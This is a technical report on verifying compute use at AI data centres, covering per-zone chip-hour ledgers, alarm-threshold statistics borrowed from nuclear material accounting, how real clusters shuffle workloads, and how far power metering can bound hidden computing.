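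An operator can't safely hide 8.4% of the site without knowing the measurement errors. Hidden work exactly equal to a zone's alarm threshold escapes detection only half the time, as does a plutonium theft exactly at the inspector's threshold. If the zones' errors are independent, the chance that none of the 20 zones raises an alarm is about one in a million. If the error is fully shared, either all the zones raise an alarm or none does, so the operator has a one in two chance of escaping detection.

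The 8.4% becomes realistic if the operator can see the verifier's readings before the month ends, because it can then add hidden work to each zone until the reading is just below the line. The verifier should therefore keep the readings secret at least until the month is over. It should also always check the sum, because 20 readings just below the line would put the sum 12.5 standard errors above zero if the errors are independent.

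The total use that fits under the lines rises with the number of zones, from 4.9% of capacity with one meter to 8.4% with 20 zones and 9.9% with 100, because each additional test raises the lines. If the operator can't see the readings and errors are independent, more zones make evenly spread use easier to detect. The amount that has an even chance of escaping separate tests falls from 3.6 million chip-hours with one meter to 2.1 million with 20 zones and 1.8 million with 100, so most of the reduction comes from the first 20 zones.

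An even chance of detection is a low standard. According to *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021), the IAEA aims for 90% detection with a 5% false-alarm rate. To meet that standard at the invented site, the hidden job would have to be at least this large, in millions of chip-hours:

| What the verifier tests | All in one zone | Spread evenly, independent errors | Spread evenly, fully shared error |
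|---|---|---|---|
| One meter for the whole site | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Each zone separately | 0.44 | 3.4 | 8.8 |
| The sum of the zone readings | 1.4 (6.3 if the error is shared) | 1.4 | 6.3 |

The worst result, 8.8 million, comes from dividing the site and testing each zone separately when all the meters share an error. The higher alarm lines are unnecessary in that case, because a shared error does not multiply false alarms. But a verifier who does not know how much of the error is shared would probably set the lines high to be safe.

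### What nuclear statisticians concluded

Statisticians working on nuclear material accounting studied this problem decades ago, and their results are discouraging for zones. Avenhaus and colleagues consider an inspector who chooses a test and an adversary who then arranges a fixed total loss over several periods in whatever way is hardest to detect. The test with the highest guaranteed chance of detection adds all the periods together and ignores the intermediate stock measurements. They cite *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*, by Avenhaus and Jaech, for the proof that neither side can improve on its choice. Avenhaus and Spannagel extend the conclusion to areas, finding that treating the whole plant as one area is best for overall detection. They call what an inspector loses by dividing the plant "the penalty of localization".

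The adversary's best strategy is to put more of the losses where measurements are poor, in proportion to what each period or area contributes to the variance of the total (the square of its standard error). In a cluster of equal zones with equally good independent meters, this means spreading the hidden work evenly. If one zone's meter had twice the error of the others, its variance would be four times as large, and the operator would do best to hide four times as much work there. A large share of the hidden work can therefore end up in a single zone with a neglected meter.

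An example from Avenhaus and Spannagel reconciles this with the large improvement when a hidden job stays in one zone. They consider two areas with equal, independent errors and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. They choose a loss that the combined test misses exactly half the time, however the loss is divided. Separate tests miss it 34.6% of the time if it is all in one area and 61.9% of the time if it is split equally. Their graph shows that separate tests do better once one area contains more than about four-fifths of the loss.

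The rule in favour of one overall balance is right for a verifier who expects the worst case, in which the operator spreads hidden work perfectly across the zones. An operator may not be able to do that if the job needs tightly linked chips and traffic between zones is restricted, or if only one hall's staff know about the hidden work.

The verifier can use both tests if it divides the allowed false-alarm rate between them. Avenhaus and colleagues warn that running every available test at once would let the false-alarm rate get out of control. Suppose the verifier allots 2.5% to the sum and 2.5% to the 20 zones together. The alarm threshold is then 1.96 standard errors for the sum and 3.02 for each zone. With independent errors, a million hidden in one zone is still almost certain to raise an alarm. If the operator spreads the million evenly, the sum test detects it 54% of the time, down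 from 66% when that test has the full 5%. The split looks worthwhile because it lowers detection of an evenly spread million by 12 percentage points but lets the verifier locate a million hidden in one zone.

Avenhaus and colleagues also assume that the operator has not falsified the data. In their field, inspectors check this separately by taking their own measurements. The assumption is harder to satisfy for compute, because declared use is the largest entry in the ledger and the operator supplies it. Even in a perfectly metered zone, an operator can hide other work by overstating how much compute a declared job used, so the statistics apply only to what remains after someone has checked the declarations.

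### Dividing the month as well as the site

An operator can make a job look evenly spread without splitting it into small pieces. If all 100,000 chips run the hidden job for ten hours, the job uses one million chip-hours and has the cluster's full network. At the end of the month, every zone shows the same small gap of 50,000 chip-hours.

Shorter accounting periods would expose a ten-hour burst. If the 3% error also applies to a single day, the burst produces a gap of 13.9 standard errors in every zone that day. Checking 20 zones over 30 days means 600 balances, which raises the alarm line to 3.76 standard errors, still far below the gap. The operator could respond by splitting the ten hours across the month and using every chip for 20 minutes a day, which would be hard to see in a daily account but would stand out in an hourly one. The operator can't keep shortening the bursts indefinitely,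 because saving one job and loading another takes time, and the amount depends on the job.

Frequent balances, like small zones, increase the number of tests and so raise the threshold each test needs. Hourly accounts for 20 zones over a month would require 14,400 tests, with a threshold of about 4.5 standard errors. An operator with access to the readings could then stay just below the threshold every hour and hide 13.5% of capacity. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives an extreme example, a one-megawatt data centre with 100,000 sensor channels that monitor the equipment for faults. Testing each channel once a second makes 8.64 billion tests a day. Limiting false alerts to one every ten days requires a threshold of nearly 6.8 standard deviations, which makes slowly developing faults difficult to detect. The paper proposes keeping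 simple local limits for urgent dangers and looking for slower changes by accumulating evidence and comparing equipment across the fleet.

Avenhaus and Spannagel describe the same difference between tests of material accounts. Testing each period separately is better at showing when an abrupt loss happened, while a running total from the start is more effective at detecting a slow loss. The running total becomes more reliable the longer the inspector waits, so a faster conclusion is less certain.

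A recent test on simulated data suggests that combining evidence over a day makes disguised training easier to detect. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for the regular rise and fall in electricity use that training produces, in five-minute windows. The most effective disguise they found hides training in up to 73% of windows. A day has 288 windows, which gives the verifier more chances to detect training but also more chances of a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, an innocent site would have at least one false alarm on about 94% of days if the windows were independent. Kimpson and colleagues instead combine the evidence over a day and hold the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per run, and they still detect at least 87% of the disguised runs. Their test detects whether training took place and does not directly measure how many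 chip-hours it used.

### How small should a zone be?

Smaller zones let a verifier find smaller concentrated jobs. The table uses the same 100,000 chips, 3% error and 5% false-alarm rate for the site.

| Zones | Chips in each | Alarm line (standard errors) | Job in one zone that the verifier detects 90% of the time (chip-hours) | Total that fits under all the lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1.64 | 6.3 million | 4.9% of capacity |
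| 20 | 5,000 | 2.80 | 440,000 | 8.4% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 3.28 | 99,000 | 9.9% |
| 1,389 | 72 (one rack) | 3.96 | 8,200 | 11.9% |

Dividing one zone into 1,389 makes the smallest detectable job nearly 800 times smaller, as long as the job fits in one rack. A rack has 51,840 chip-hours in a month, so a hidden job of a million chip-hours would need at least 20 racks, even if they did nothing else. To avoid an obvious gap, the operator would have to spread the job across many more racks, and its data would then have to cross all their boundaries. Small zones are therefore most useful when the verifier can also limit or record traffic between them.

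The table somewhat understates what small zones can detect, because it gives every meter the same percentage error, although finer metering should be more accurate. If rack meters had a 1% error, the total that could stay below every detection threshold would be 4.0% of capacity, which is better than the 4.9% for a single site meter with a 3% error. This improvement would come from the better meters, and it would disappear if the main uncertainty was how much computing the chips do per unit of electricity.

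Small zones also make the accounts harder to keep. A declared training run on 32,000 chips would appear in at least seven ledgers with zones of 5,000 chips, and in at least 445 with rack-sized zones. Each ledger needs the correct share of the run and the correct date for each time a server moved or broke. Ordinary clerical mistakes could easily exceed the 8,200 chip-hours that a rack-sized zone is meant to reveal. For example, recording a working rack as idle for five days creates an error of 8,640 chip-hours. The verifier would also have to secure and inspect 1,389 meters instead of 20, and the operator would have to disclose what each rack was doing, which it may regard as a trade secret.

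The right zone size depends on the smallest job the rule is meant to prevent. If that job takes a million chip-hours, 20 zones are enough to detect it if it runs entirely within one zone, and dividing the site into racks would mostly create more entries to reconcile. If the rule covers experiments of 10,000 chip-hours, zones of 5,000 chips are far too large to detect them. Rack-sized zones could reveal such an experiment, but an operator could evade detection by dividing it between a few racks.

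## How workloads behave in operating clusters

A chip-hour ledger is easiest to keep when a zone has the same working chips all month, each chip has one purpose, one owner answers for all of them, and every job begins and ends inside one zone and one accounting period. Records from working clusters show that operators routinely break all four conditions, mostly to keep expensive chips busy, so a verifier would find the same irregularities at an honest site. Most of these records appear in papers that present a new scheduler or repair system, so their authors have a reason to emphasize waste and breakdowns.

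### Faulty machines and their replacements

In most large training runs, all the chips work in step, so one faulty chip stops the rest until the operator restarts the job from a checkpoint, a saved state of the run. According to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), Meta's Llama 3 run, which the company reported in 2024, had 419 interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours.

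*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job was interrupted 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers, or about nine times a day in total if each server held eight GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, most often through faulty GPU memory.

Larger jobs stop more often. *SPARe* (2026) cites measurements in which the time between failures fell in proportion to the number of GPUs, for jobs with more than 32. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. Restarting the whole job can take ten minutes, which would leave only 44% of the time for training. Scaling up the failure rate of their own smaller job gives a failure about every 50 minutes, again assuming eight GPUs per server, so the 18-minute estimate looks pessimistic. The two estimates imply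 that the job would stop between 29 and 80 times a day.

After a failure, the operator usually replaces the faulty machine with a spare, so the set of chips working on the job changes. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes how ByteDance decides how many spares to keep. The company estimates how often machines fail, works out how many are likely to fail at once, and keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases. The spares wait in a low-power sleep mode. If a spare in zone B takes over from a machine in zone A, each zone's chip list is still correct, but part of the job has moved from zone A's ledger to zone B's.

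ByteDance's software also removes healthy machines. When it can't identify which machine in a group is at fault, it removes the whole group and lets training continue without it. In one case it removed six machines, and several days of stress tests traced the fault to two of them. A chip under a stress test is busy but does no work for any customer. If the operator's ledger had only the categories "use", "idle" and "down", the operator would probably record the chip as down, but a power meter would show high power draw, just as it would if the chip were running a hidden job.

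Even a well-run job leaves a lot of downtime to verify. Wan and colleagues report that one three-month job on 9,600 GPUs was productive up to 97% of the time. The other 3% is about 620,000 chip-hours over 90 days. By comparison, the hidden job in the worked example of 20 zones was one million chip-hours.

People also stop jobs on purpose. Wan and colleagues collected about 55,000 incidents from 778,135 training jobs over three months, and 9,582 of them were manual restarts to change code or data. One job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days. After some restarts, the engineers went back several steps and repeated them to check that the new code gave the same results. A verifier that estimates a job's chip-hours from the number of finished training steps will miss these repeats and credit too few hours, but if it accepts whatever the operator claims for repeats, the operator could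 hide other work by reporting it as repeated steps.

Newer software lets a job shrink and grow without stopping. Salpekar and colleagues split a job into 10 to 20 copies of the model, which train on different data and regularly combine their corrections. When a GPU fails, only its copy drops out. That copy later fetches the current state from a healthy one and rejoins. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised productive time to 80%. At that scale, each copy runs on 4,900 to 9,800 GPUs, so one faulty chip can remove as many chips from the job as a whole zone contained in the worked example. The ledger must therefore record when each group of chips joined and left, because the number of chips in the job changes as it runs.

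Small clusters have fewer disruptions. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports 21 faults in three months on a cluster of about 800 GPUs, all used by one tenant. It is reasonable to approximate that cluster as having fixed membership and a single owner.

### Borrowed and shared chips

Cloud companies sell spare capacity at a discount as "spot" capacity, which they can take back when a more important job needs it. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a month of records from a production cluster of 10,365 GPUs. On average, the scheduler evicted about 49.5% of spot tasks. The rate fell to 2.3% in quiet hours and reached 93.5% in the late-morning peak.

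If the provider evicts a task before its guaranteed time is up, the provider can't charge for the time used, and a task without a checkpoint loses its work. A verifier who compares billed hours with available hours would therefore find a gap even if the operator had hidden nothing, and an operator could claim that a hidden job was a series of evicted tasks.

The same cluster served several organisations, whose demand for its A100 chips rose and fell at different times. When a zone serves several organisations, no single owner can explain all its work. The operator can say which customer had each chip and when, but only the customer knows what the job was for.

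A scheduler's records don't always show whose work a cluster is running. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes a cluster where researchers at partner institutions send questions to language models through a gateway. They need an access key but no account on the cluster. The scheduler holds one long-lived allocation, ranging from a single GPU to an eight-GPU server, for each model that stays loaded. The gateway counts the requests, so finding out whose work used an allocation requires joining the gateway's records to the scheduler's.

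Two workloads can also share one chip. *Valve* (2026) describes a production system that runs less urgent inference in the gaps left by urgent inference, and measures the leftover capacity as a share of the GPU's time slices. An hour on such a chip may be 0.6 chip-hours for one user and 0.4 for another. Duan and colleagues found that 80% of customers' requests in July 2020 were for part of a GPU, while almost all requests in October 2024 were for whole GPUs. Most sharing may therefore happen inside the operator's own software, where it would not show up in customers' orders.

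### When inference is part of training

A ledger that gives each chip one purpose would list some zones as training and others as inference, but DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, has described moving servers between the two every day. According to its account, as reproduced in DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) and by the vendor Atlas Cloud, all the servers answer users' questions during the day, when demand is high, and some switch to research and training at night. On the one day with published figures, inference used 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average, with eight GPUs each. If research and training used the difference between the peak and the average, they took up 9,840 chip-hours that day. Over a month of such days, a ledger that listed all these servers as inference would mislabel almost 300,000 chip-hours of research and training.

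The switch between inference and training can be much faster. In *TIDE* (2026), every GPU holds a program for each, one active and the other asleep, and the system swaps them partway through a single training step. Hourly readings would therefore combine the two workloads.

TIDE is built for reinforcement learning, which many developers use after a model's initial training. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a piece of software, and produces a long series of outputs. Engineers call each attempt a "rollout". A program scores the rollout, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Then the updated model tries again. Producing rollouts is inference and runs on the same kind of software that serves a chatbot, but the rollouts are used only to train the model.

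Rollouts take up most of the time in reinforcement learning. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured reinforcement learning on 16 GPUs with two models on multi-turn tasks, and rollouts took more than 70% of the total time. Suppose a job uses 1,000 chips for ten days, or 240,000 chip-hours, alternating between rollouts and weight updates, with 70% of the time on rollouts. An operator who counts only the updates as training would declare 72,000 chip-hours of training and 168,000 of inference, and both entries would correctly describe what the chips were doing.

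Rollouts can also run far from the rest of the job. Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real traffic on eight GPUs serving users and found that, on average, only 18.9% of their computing capacity was in use. Their system puts the rollout model on the same GPUs as the chatbot, where it uses whatever capacity users don't need at the time. These GPUs can belong to a different team, be in another data centre, and join or leave the job between training steps. Few weights change in each step, so the system sends only the changes, and an update took under 20 seconds even on a fairly slow link.

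The tests used at most 48 training GPUs and 64 serving GPUs, so they show that the method works at small scale, but not that large operators rely on it. *ModelLess* (2026) describes related systems, including Lyra, a scheduler that lends idle inference GPUs to training jobs and later reclaims them. The motive for all these systems is to use the idle four-fifths of a chip that the operator has already paid for.

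A zone of borrowed serving GPUs would look like an inference zone most of the time, with text going in and out and an occasional burst of new weights. Any cap on traffic between zones would have to account for those bursts. It makes sense for the ledger to count rollouts toward the training run whose weights they update, whatever the zone is called. This leaves a gap when a company saves a model's outputs and trains on them a month later, because it may not have decided what the outputs were for when it generated them.

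### Runs that cross buildings and months

Salpekar and colleagues say that a training cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably spans several buildings. Meta divides each building into "AI Zones", groups of racks behind the same set of switches. Links between AI Zones carry much less traffic than links within them, and messages between zones take about twice as long as messages between racks in the same zone. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model inside one AI Zone or building and sends only the combined corrections to the model any further.

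This partly helps a verifier, because the operator has already built boundaries with limited traffic across them for its own reasons. But a run of this kind crosses several of those boundaries throughout the day, so no single zone's ledger can record all of it.

Some training runs already span several sites. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, wrote that Google had trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested training between two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI also estimated that spreading one enormous run over 23 sites, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre, would lengthen training by at most 5%, and that the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres.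 It still expects companies to prefer a single large campus if they can get enough electricity for it, because distance adds points of failure and engineering work. A verifier should probably expect multi-building runs to be routine and runs over thousands of kilometres to be exceptional.

Inference also moves between sites. *SageServe* (2025) presents a method that cloud companies can use to forecast demand and start or stop copies of a model in different regions to match it. In a test on a week of real traffic with more than ten million requests, the method used 25% fewer GPU-hours.

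A running job can also move to other machines. Patel and colleagues describe Microsoft's Singularity system, which saves a job's full state and resumes it on other machines. The user's program doesn't have to do anything, so the customer's own notes may show one continuous job where the zone ledgers show two.

Accounting for compute by month causes the same problem as accounting for it by building, because the jobs most likely to matter to a rule on large training runs are the least likely to fit in one period. In the records that Duan and colleagues studied, 90% of tasks finished within 6.4 hours, but the longest 1% ran for at least 19.8 days. A 19.8-day job that starts at a random time has about a two in three chance of running past the end of a 30-day month. Llama 3's 54 days of training could not have fit in one month.

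### One job in three ledgers

This example uses three zones of 5,000 chips each and a 30-day month. A training run starts on 4,000 chips in zone A and runs for ten days. The operator saves a checkpoint, then resumes the run for another 12 days across 2,000 chips in zone B and 3,000 in zone C. The run uses 4,000 × 240 chip-hours in zone A, 2,000 × 288 in zone B and 3,000 × 288 in zone C. The other entries below are invented.

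| Chip-hours | Zone A | Zone B | Zone C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 3,600,000 | 3,600,000 | 3,600,000 |
| This run | 960,000 | 576,000 | 864,000 |
| Other declared use | 2,460,000 | 2,850,000 | 2,580,000 |
| Verified idle time | 120,000 | 110,000 | 100,000 |
| Verified downtime | 60,000 | 64,000 | 56,000 |
| Unaccounted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each zone's ledger balances, and every entry is true. But suppose a rule requires the operator to report any training run of more than a million chip-hours. The run used 2.4 million, but none of the three ledgers shows a run that large. The verifier can see the run's full size only if the three entries carry the same run identifier, a label that stays with the job when it stops, moves or changes size. Adding up the zones' totals would not help, because the site's total is the same whether the entries came from one run or three.

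The identifier also has to stay the same from month to month. If the run starts on the 25th, the first month's accounts show 576,000 chip-hours and the second month's show 1,824,000, and neither figure is the run's total.

Operators have their own reasons to keep a run identifier. Using 73 days of operating logs from a 504-GPU cluster, *From Detection to Recovery* concludes that training jobs need a record that covers a whole session and tracks its checkpoints, so that a job can resume instead of starting over. Its findings also depended on organisations sharing measurements, and a run identifier would need similar sharing wherever a job crosses from one company's machines to another's.

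Each entry needs to name the checkpoint it started from as well as the run it belongs to. Suppose the engineers had resumed zone A's checkpoint in two separate experiments, one in zone B and one in zone C. The chips would have done the same 2.4 million chip-hours of work, but the model from zone B would have taken 1,536,000 chip-hours to train and the model from zone C 1,824,000. With both the run and the starting checkpoint recorded, the verifier can work out either the total work or the work that went into a particular model, depending on which the rule limits.

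The operator writes the label, so it could give the work in zones B and C new names, but it would still have to move the checkpoint out of zone A. Wan and colleagues say that checkpoints are often terabytes in size, so a record of traffic between the zones might show the transfer. Re-running a few declared steps could also test whether the "new" run began from fresh weights.

### What schedulers and bills record

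Operators already record much of what a ledger needs, because they have to decide which job gets which chip and whom to charge. These records are better at showing where a job ran than what it did. *OmniPilot* (2026) tried to learn how people were running language models from the records of 500,000 jobs in Slurm, a widely used scheduler. Slurm had recorded how heavily each job used its chips and how the job ended, but not which model it ran. Only 903 jobs could be recognised as resembling vLLM, a common program for serving language models. The researchers could have looked in users' job scripts but chose not to for privacy reasons, and a verifier would also have to decide whether to read them.

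Alibaba's public records for 2026 are more detailed. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) analysed 40.1 million of them. They include the type of job and model, the number and type of GPUs requested, the duration, and the machine assigned to the job, which other tables link to a rack. These details are enough to place a job in a zone, but not to show that it ran. In 52.7% of the records, the scheduler had assigned the job to a machine with enough GPUs, but the job's software never became ready to start. The share of chip-hours could be quite different. Some users can also hand back their GPUs for a while and keep the job open, which Alibaba records in an hourly table but not in the summary that Zhang and Liao used.

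| Record | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Slurm's job database | How heavily a job used its chips and how it ended | The model and the purpose |
| Alibaba's job summary | Type of job, GPUs requested, machine, duration | Periods when the user had handed the GPUs back |
| Gateway for a shared model | Requests from each user | Work that bypasses the gateway |
| Cloud bill | Hours the customer paid for | Tasks evicted before their guaranteed time |
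| Meta's fault-finding traces | Which GPUs are taking part in a run, every 5 to 20 seconds | Anything older, unless someone saves it |

Meta's traces, which Salpekar and colleagues use to find faulty machines, come closest to showing which chips actually worked on a run. They take up less than a megabyte per GPU and are stored only temporarily in a server's memory. A verifier who wanted to use them as evidence would have to arrange for someone to save them.

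*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) suggests that AI companies track how they divide their compute between uses, and that governments set up confidential ways for them to report it. The operator would presumably compile those reports from records like the ones in the table. It also controls the machines, the scheduler, the clocks and the database, so it can delete a job, rename it or run it outside the scheduler. A commitment, which fixes a record at the time of writing, would stop the operator from changing an entry later, but not from writing a false entry in the first place.

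Two of the operator's logs can agree and still both miss a job started outside the scheduler. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) compares two records from a 448-GPU cluster at MIT: the GPUs that the scheduler had assigned to jobs, and the GPUs for which sensors reported data. The two counts typically matched, and in 90% of minutes the sensors covered at least 86% of the assigned GPUs. But the sensor data covered only GPUs with a scheduled job, and the study assumed that all the others were idle and drew 40 watts. That assumption is sensible in a study of electricity demand, but a zone's accounts that relied on it would list GPUs running a hidden job as idle.

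Customers are a better check because they keep their own copies of the bills. These can be compared with the operator's records, much as shippers' and receivers' figures are compared at nuclear plants, so both parties would have to lie to hide a false entry. This works for rented chips, but a company that trains its own models on its own chips has no customer to ask, and it may well be the one whose work the rule is meant to limit.

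That leaves measurements that the operator doesn't control, such as a power meter that the verifier reads directly. Data from the MIT cluster suggest that matching the meter's readings to the scheduler's records will be hard even when nobody is cheating. Changes in the number of assigned GPUs explained only 31% of the variation in power between consecutive five-minute intervals, and the rest came from jobs whose power draw changed as they ran.

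## Experiments on metering a zone's power

Experiments from 2026 suggest that power readings are poor evidence of how much computing a zone did, but much better evidence of whether it trained a model. A verifier can check an operator's logs independently with its own power meter, because every arithmetic step uses energy. The sensor sits on a supply cable outside the chip, where the operator's software can't change its readings, and engineers can add one to an existing data centre.

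### Why joules do not convert into operations

If every operation used the same energy, a verifier could subtract a chip's idle power, divide what remained by the energy per operation, and have the total. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* writes the relation as

power = r × F + P₀

Here F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation uses, and P₀ is the power the chip draws for other reasons, such as leakage current and cooling. The operator's choices affect all three, but the meter shows the verifier only the total power.

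To find out how much r varies, the researchers had an Nvidia A100 GPU multiply matrices of one size under 60 combinations of conditions. The number format mattered most, changing the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. A chip can represent a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter numbers need less circuitry. The values of the numbers changed the energy by a factor of 1.88, because circuits use energy when bits flip, and multiplying zeros flips very few. Fetching data from more distant memory added only about 4%, though it would probably matter more for work that depends heavily on memory.

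The energy per operation also rises with the square of the voltage. The researchers couldn't control the chip's clock speed, which determines the voltage, so they assumed the voltage varied by the usual 10% either way. The energy per operation then differs by a factor of about 1.5 between the lowest and highest voltages.

Across the 60 combinations, the energy used per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so one joule could power anywhere from about 1.3 trillion operations down to about 51 billion. The lowest figure is for 8-bit multiplication of zeros, which computes nothing useful. But even among 16-bit operations, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

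Idle power varies too. The A100 drew 62.9 watts before it had started any GPU program and 96.2 watts just after heavy work. A verifier who subtracted the wrong idle figure would misjudge the chip's computation by roughly 5% to 10% of its peak 16-bit rate.

### The most computing that a power reading cannot rule out

The study's main result is a formula for β, the largest amount of undeclared computing consistent with a power reading. β is a fraction of what the chip could do in the same period at its peak rate in the declared format. The formula assumes that the meter is accurate and that the declared work ran. It counts every operation the chip executes, including repeats.

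The chip's total energy is the energy for the declared work, plus the energy for any extra work, plus the overhead. The verifier can object only if the total is more than the declared work could have used on its own, with the most expensive operations and the highest overhead. The room for extra work is therefore greatest when the declared work and the overhead actually used as little energy as possible and each extra operation was as cheap as possible. The extra work also has to fit into the time that the declared work left free. The smaller of these two limits applies:

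β(h) = min[s·h + b, (1 − h)·γ]

- **h** is the declared work as a fraction of the operations the chip could have done at its peak rate in the declared format.
- **s** is the gap between the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, divided by the lowest energy an extra operation can use.
- **b** is the gap between the highest and lowest overhead power, divided by the power the chip would need to run those cheapest extra operations at the declared format's peak rate.
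- **γ** is the chip's peak rate in the format of the extra work, divided by its peak rate in the declared format.

The energy limit, s·h + b, rises with h because every declared operation adds some uncertainty about its cost. The time limit, (1 − h)·γ, falls because more declared work leaves less of the chip free. The worst case is where the two lines cross:

worst-case β = γ(s + b) / (s + γ), at h = (γ − b) / (s + γ)

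For the A100, the declared work is in 16-bit numbers, at 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. To price the extra work, the researchers added known amounts of it to a fixed ten-second window and measured how much the energy rose. The lowest figure was 0.51 picojoules, for 8-bit operations. The overhead range is 41.2 watts, after a 5% allowance for error in the readings. The chip's published peak is 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit numbers and twice that in 8-bit, so γ is 2. The calculation is then:

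- s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 = 2.14
- b = 41.2 watts / (0.51 picojoules × 312 trillion per second) = 41.2 / 159 = 0.26
- worst-case β = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) = 1.16
- h at the worst case = (2 − 0.26) / 4.14 = 0.42

If an operator declares that it is using 42% of the chip's 16-bit capacity, the power reading cannot rule out extra computing equal to 116% of that capacity. The figure exceeds 100% because the extra computing could be 8-bit operations, which the chip would run at twice the 16-bit rate in the remaining 58% of its time.

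Above 42% utilisation, only the time limit applies, and the meter doesn't help the verifier rule out anything it couldn't already rule out from the chip's peak speed and the length of the month. This is a problem because training commonly reaches 40% to 50% utilisation, so an honest training run would fall close to the point where a power meter is least informative.

The 1.16 figure is probably too pessimistic. It assumes the declared work that uses the least power, the lowest overhead and the extra work that uses the least power, and nobody has shown that one schedule can have all three. It also relies on published peak speeds, and with the speeds the researchers measured, it falls to 0.91. If the extra work has to use 16-bit numbers, which the researchers consider highly likely for training a frontier model, it falls to 0.66.

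They also looked for a lower limit on the worst case by constructing pairs of ten-second runs on another A100. Both runs in a pair did the same declared work and used almost the same energy, but one also did extra computing. The largest extra amount that passed the verifier's test was 0.41 of capacity, at a declared utilisation of 21.6%, where the formula allows 0.72. The worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. Even 0.41 would make a power meter useless as the only check on how much computing is done.

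### Restrictions that reduce the bound

Further information or assumptions can bring β down to 0.059. Each row of this table keeps the restrictions above it.

| Added restriction | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| The verifier has checked the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The verifier knows the chip's clock speed and where the data was stored, and has measured the declared work's energy by running it again | 0.34 |
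| Extra operations cost at least as much as those in two measured pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead can't have been that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The second row depends on observing the clock independently, which no verifier can do today. Without this, rerunning the work leaves β at about 1. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock frequency, but the researchers haven't tested this. The row also assumes that the verifier's chips and the operator's differ by only 0.05 picojoules per operation. Three other A100s agreed with the first to within 2% to 3%, but a difference of 0.2 picojoules, which might arise between chips from different makers, would give a β of 0.54.

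The nearly fivefold improvement in the third row comes from ruling out the operations that use the least energy, such as multiplying zeros. The researchers replaced their figure of 0.51 picojoules with 2.53, which they measured on real text in one layer of a small language model. The higher figure is a reasonable assumption about hidden training, but it is not a physical minimum for useful work, and a more efficient chip or program could make it wrong.

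All these figures come from one GPU model, and the researchers read the energy from the chip's counter. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for that counter on the A100. A verifier's meter on the supply cable would have its own calibration error and also measure losses in power conversion, so β would be somewhat larger. β could be larger still if the operator can vary the clock speed, which stayed within 3% during the main measurements.

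### Why the allowances add up across zones

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* gives no formula for more than one chip and treats that as an open problem. If the A100 result held for every chip, a zone would have an allowance of 1.16 times its capacity, and the allowances of 20 zones would add up to 1.16 times the site's capacity. Unlike independent meter errors, these allowances don't cancel, because one operator chooses the operating conditions in every zone. Metering for longer doesn't help either, since a month's allowance is 30 times a day's.

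Separate meters help when zones have different workloads. Suppose one zone declares 70% of its capacity and an equally large one declares 14%. A single meter covering both, with an average of 42% declared, would leave an allowance of 1.16. With separate meters and declarations, the busy zone has little free time, which limits its allowance to 0.60, and the quiet zone has little declared work to make the reading uncertain, which limits its allowance to 0.56. The average is 0.58, half the allowance under a single meter. But a verifier can't count on this improvement, because the operator decides how to spread its declared work.

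At the hypothetical site with 20 zones, even a β of 0.059 would allow more than ten hidden jobs of a million chip-hours each at 40% utilisation, but a single zone's allowance would cover only about half of one such job. So under the tightest restrictions, power readings could detect the job if it ran entirely in one zone, but not if the operator spread it evenly across all 20.

### Recognising training on a single chip

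A verifier may only need to know whether a zone did any training, which is easier to tell from its power draw than how much training it did. Training has a distinctive power pattern because, after the forward and backward passes, the chip updates the model's weights. This step depends mainly on memory and draws less power than the arithmetic before it.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, looked for this pattern in the current of one Nvidia H200 GPU. They clamped a sensor around its supply cables and took 10 million readings a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models, each in training and in inference, and 25 types of work unrelated to AI. A program trained on labelled recordings correctly categorized 97% of new ones, which included recordings of models it had not been trained on. Accuracy was still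 about 95% at 38,000 readings a second, so the expensive high-speed equipment may be unnecessary.

They then recorded another 680 runs of training that they had altered to look less like training. After learning from any three of the four types of alteration, the program recognised the remaining type at least 99% of the time in three of the four cases. The exception was a light form of fine-tuning that changes few of the model's weights, which the program recognised in 48% to 88% of recordings. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during a weight update raised this to at least 98%.

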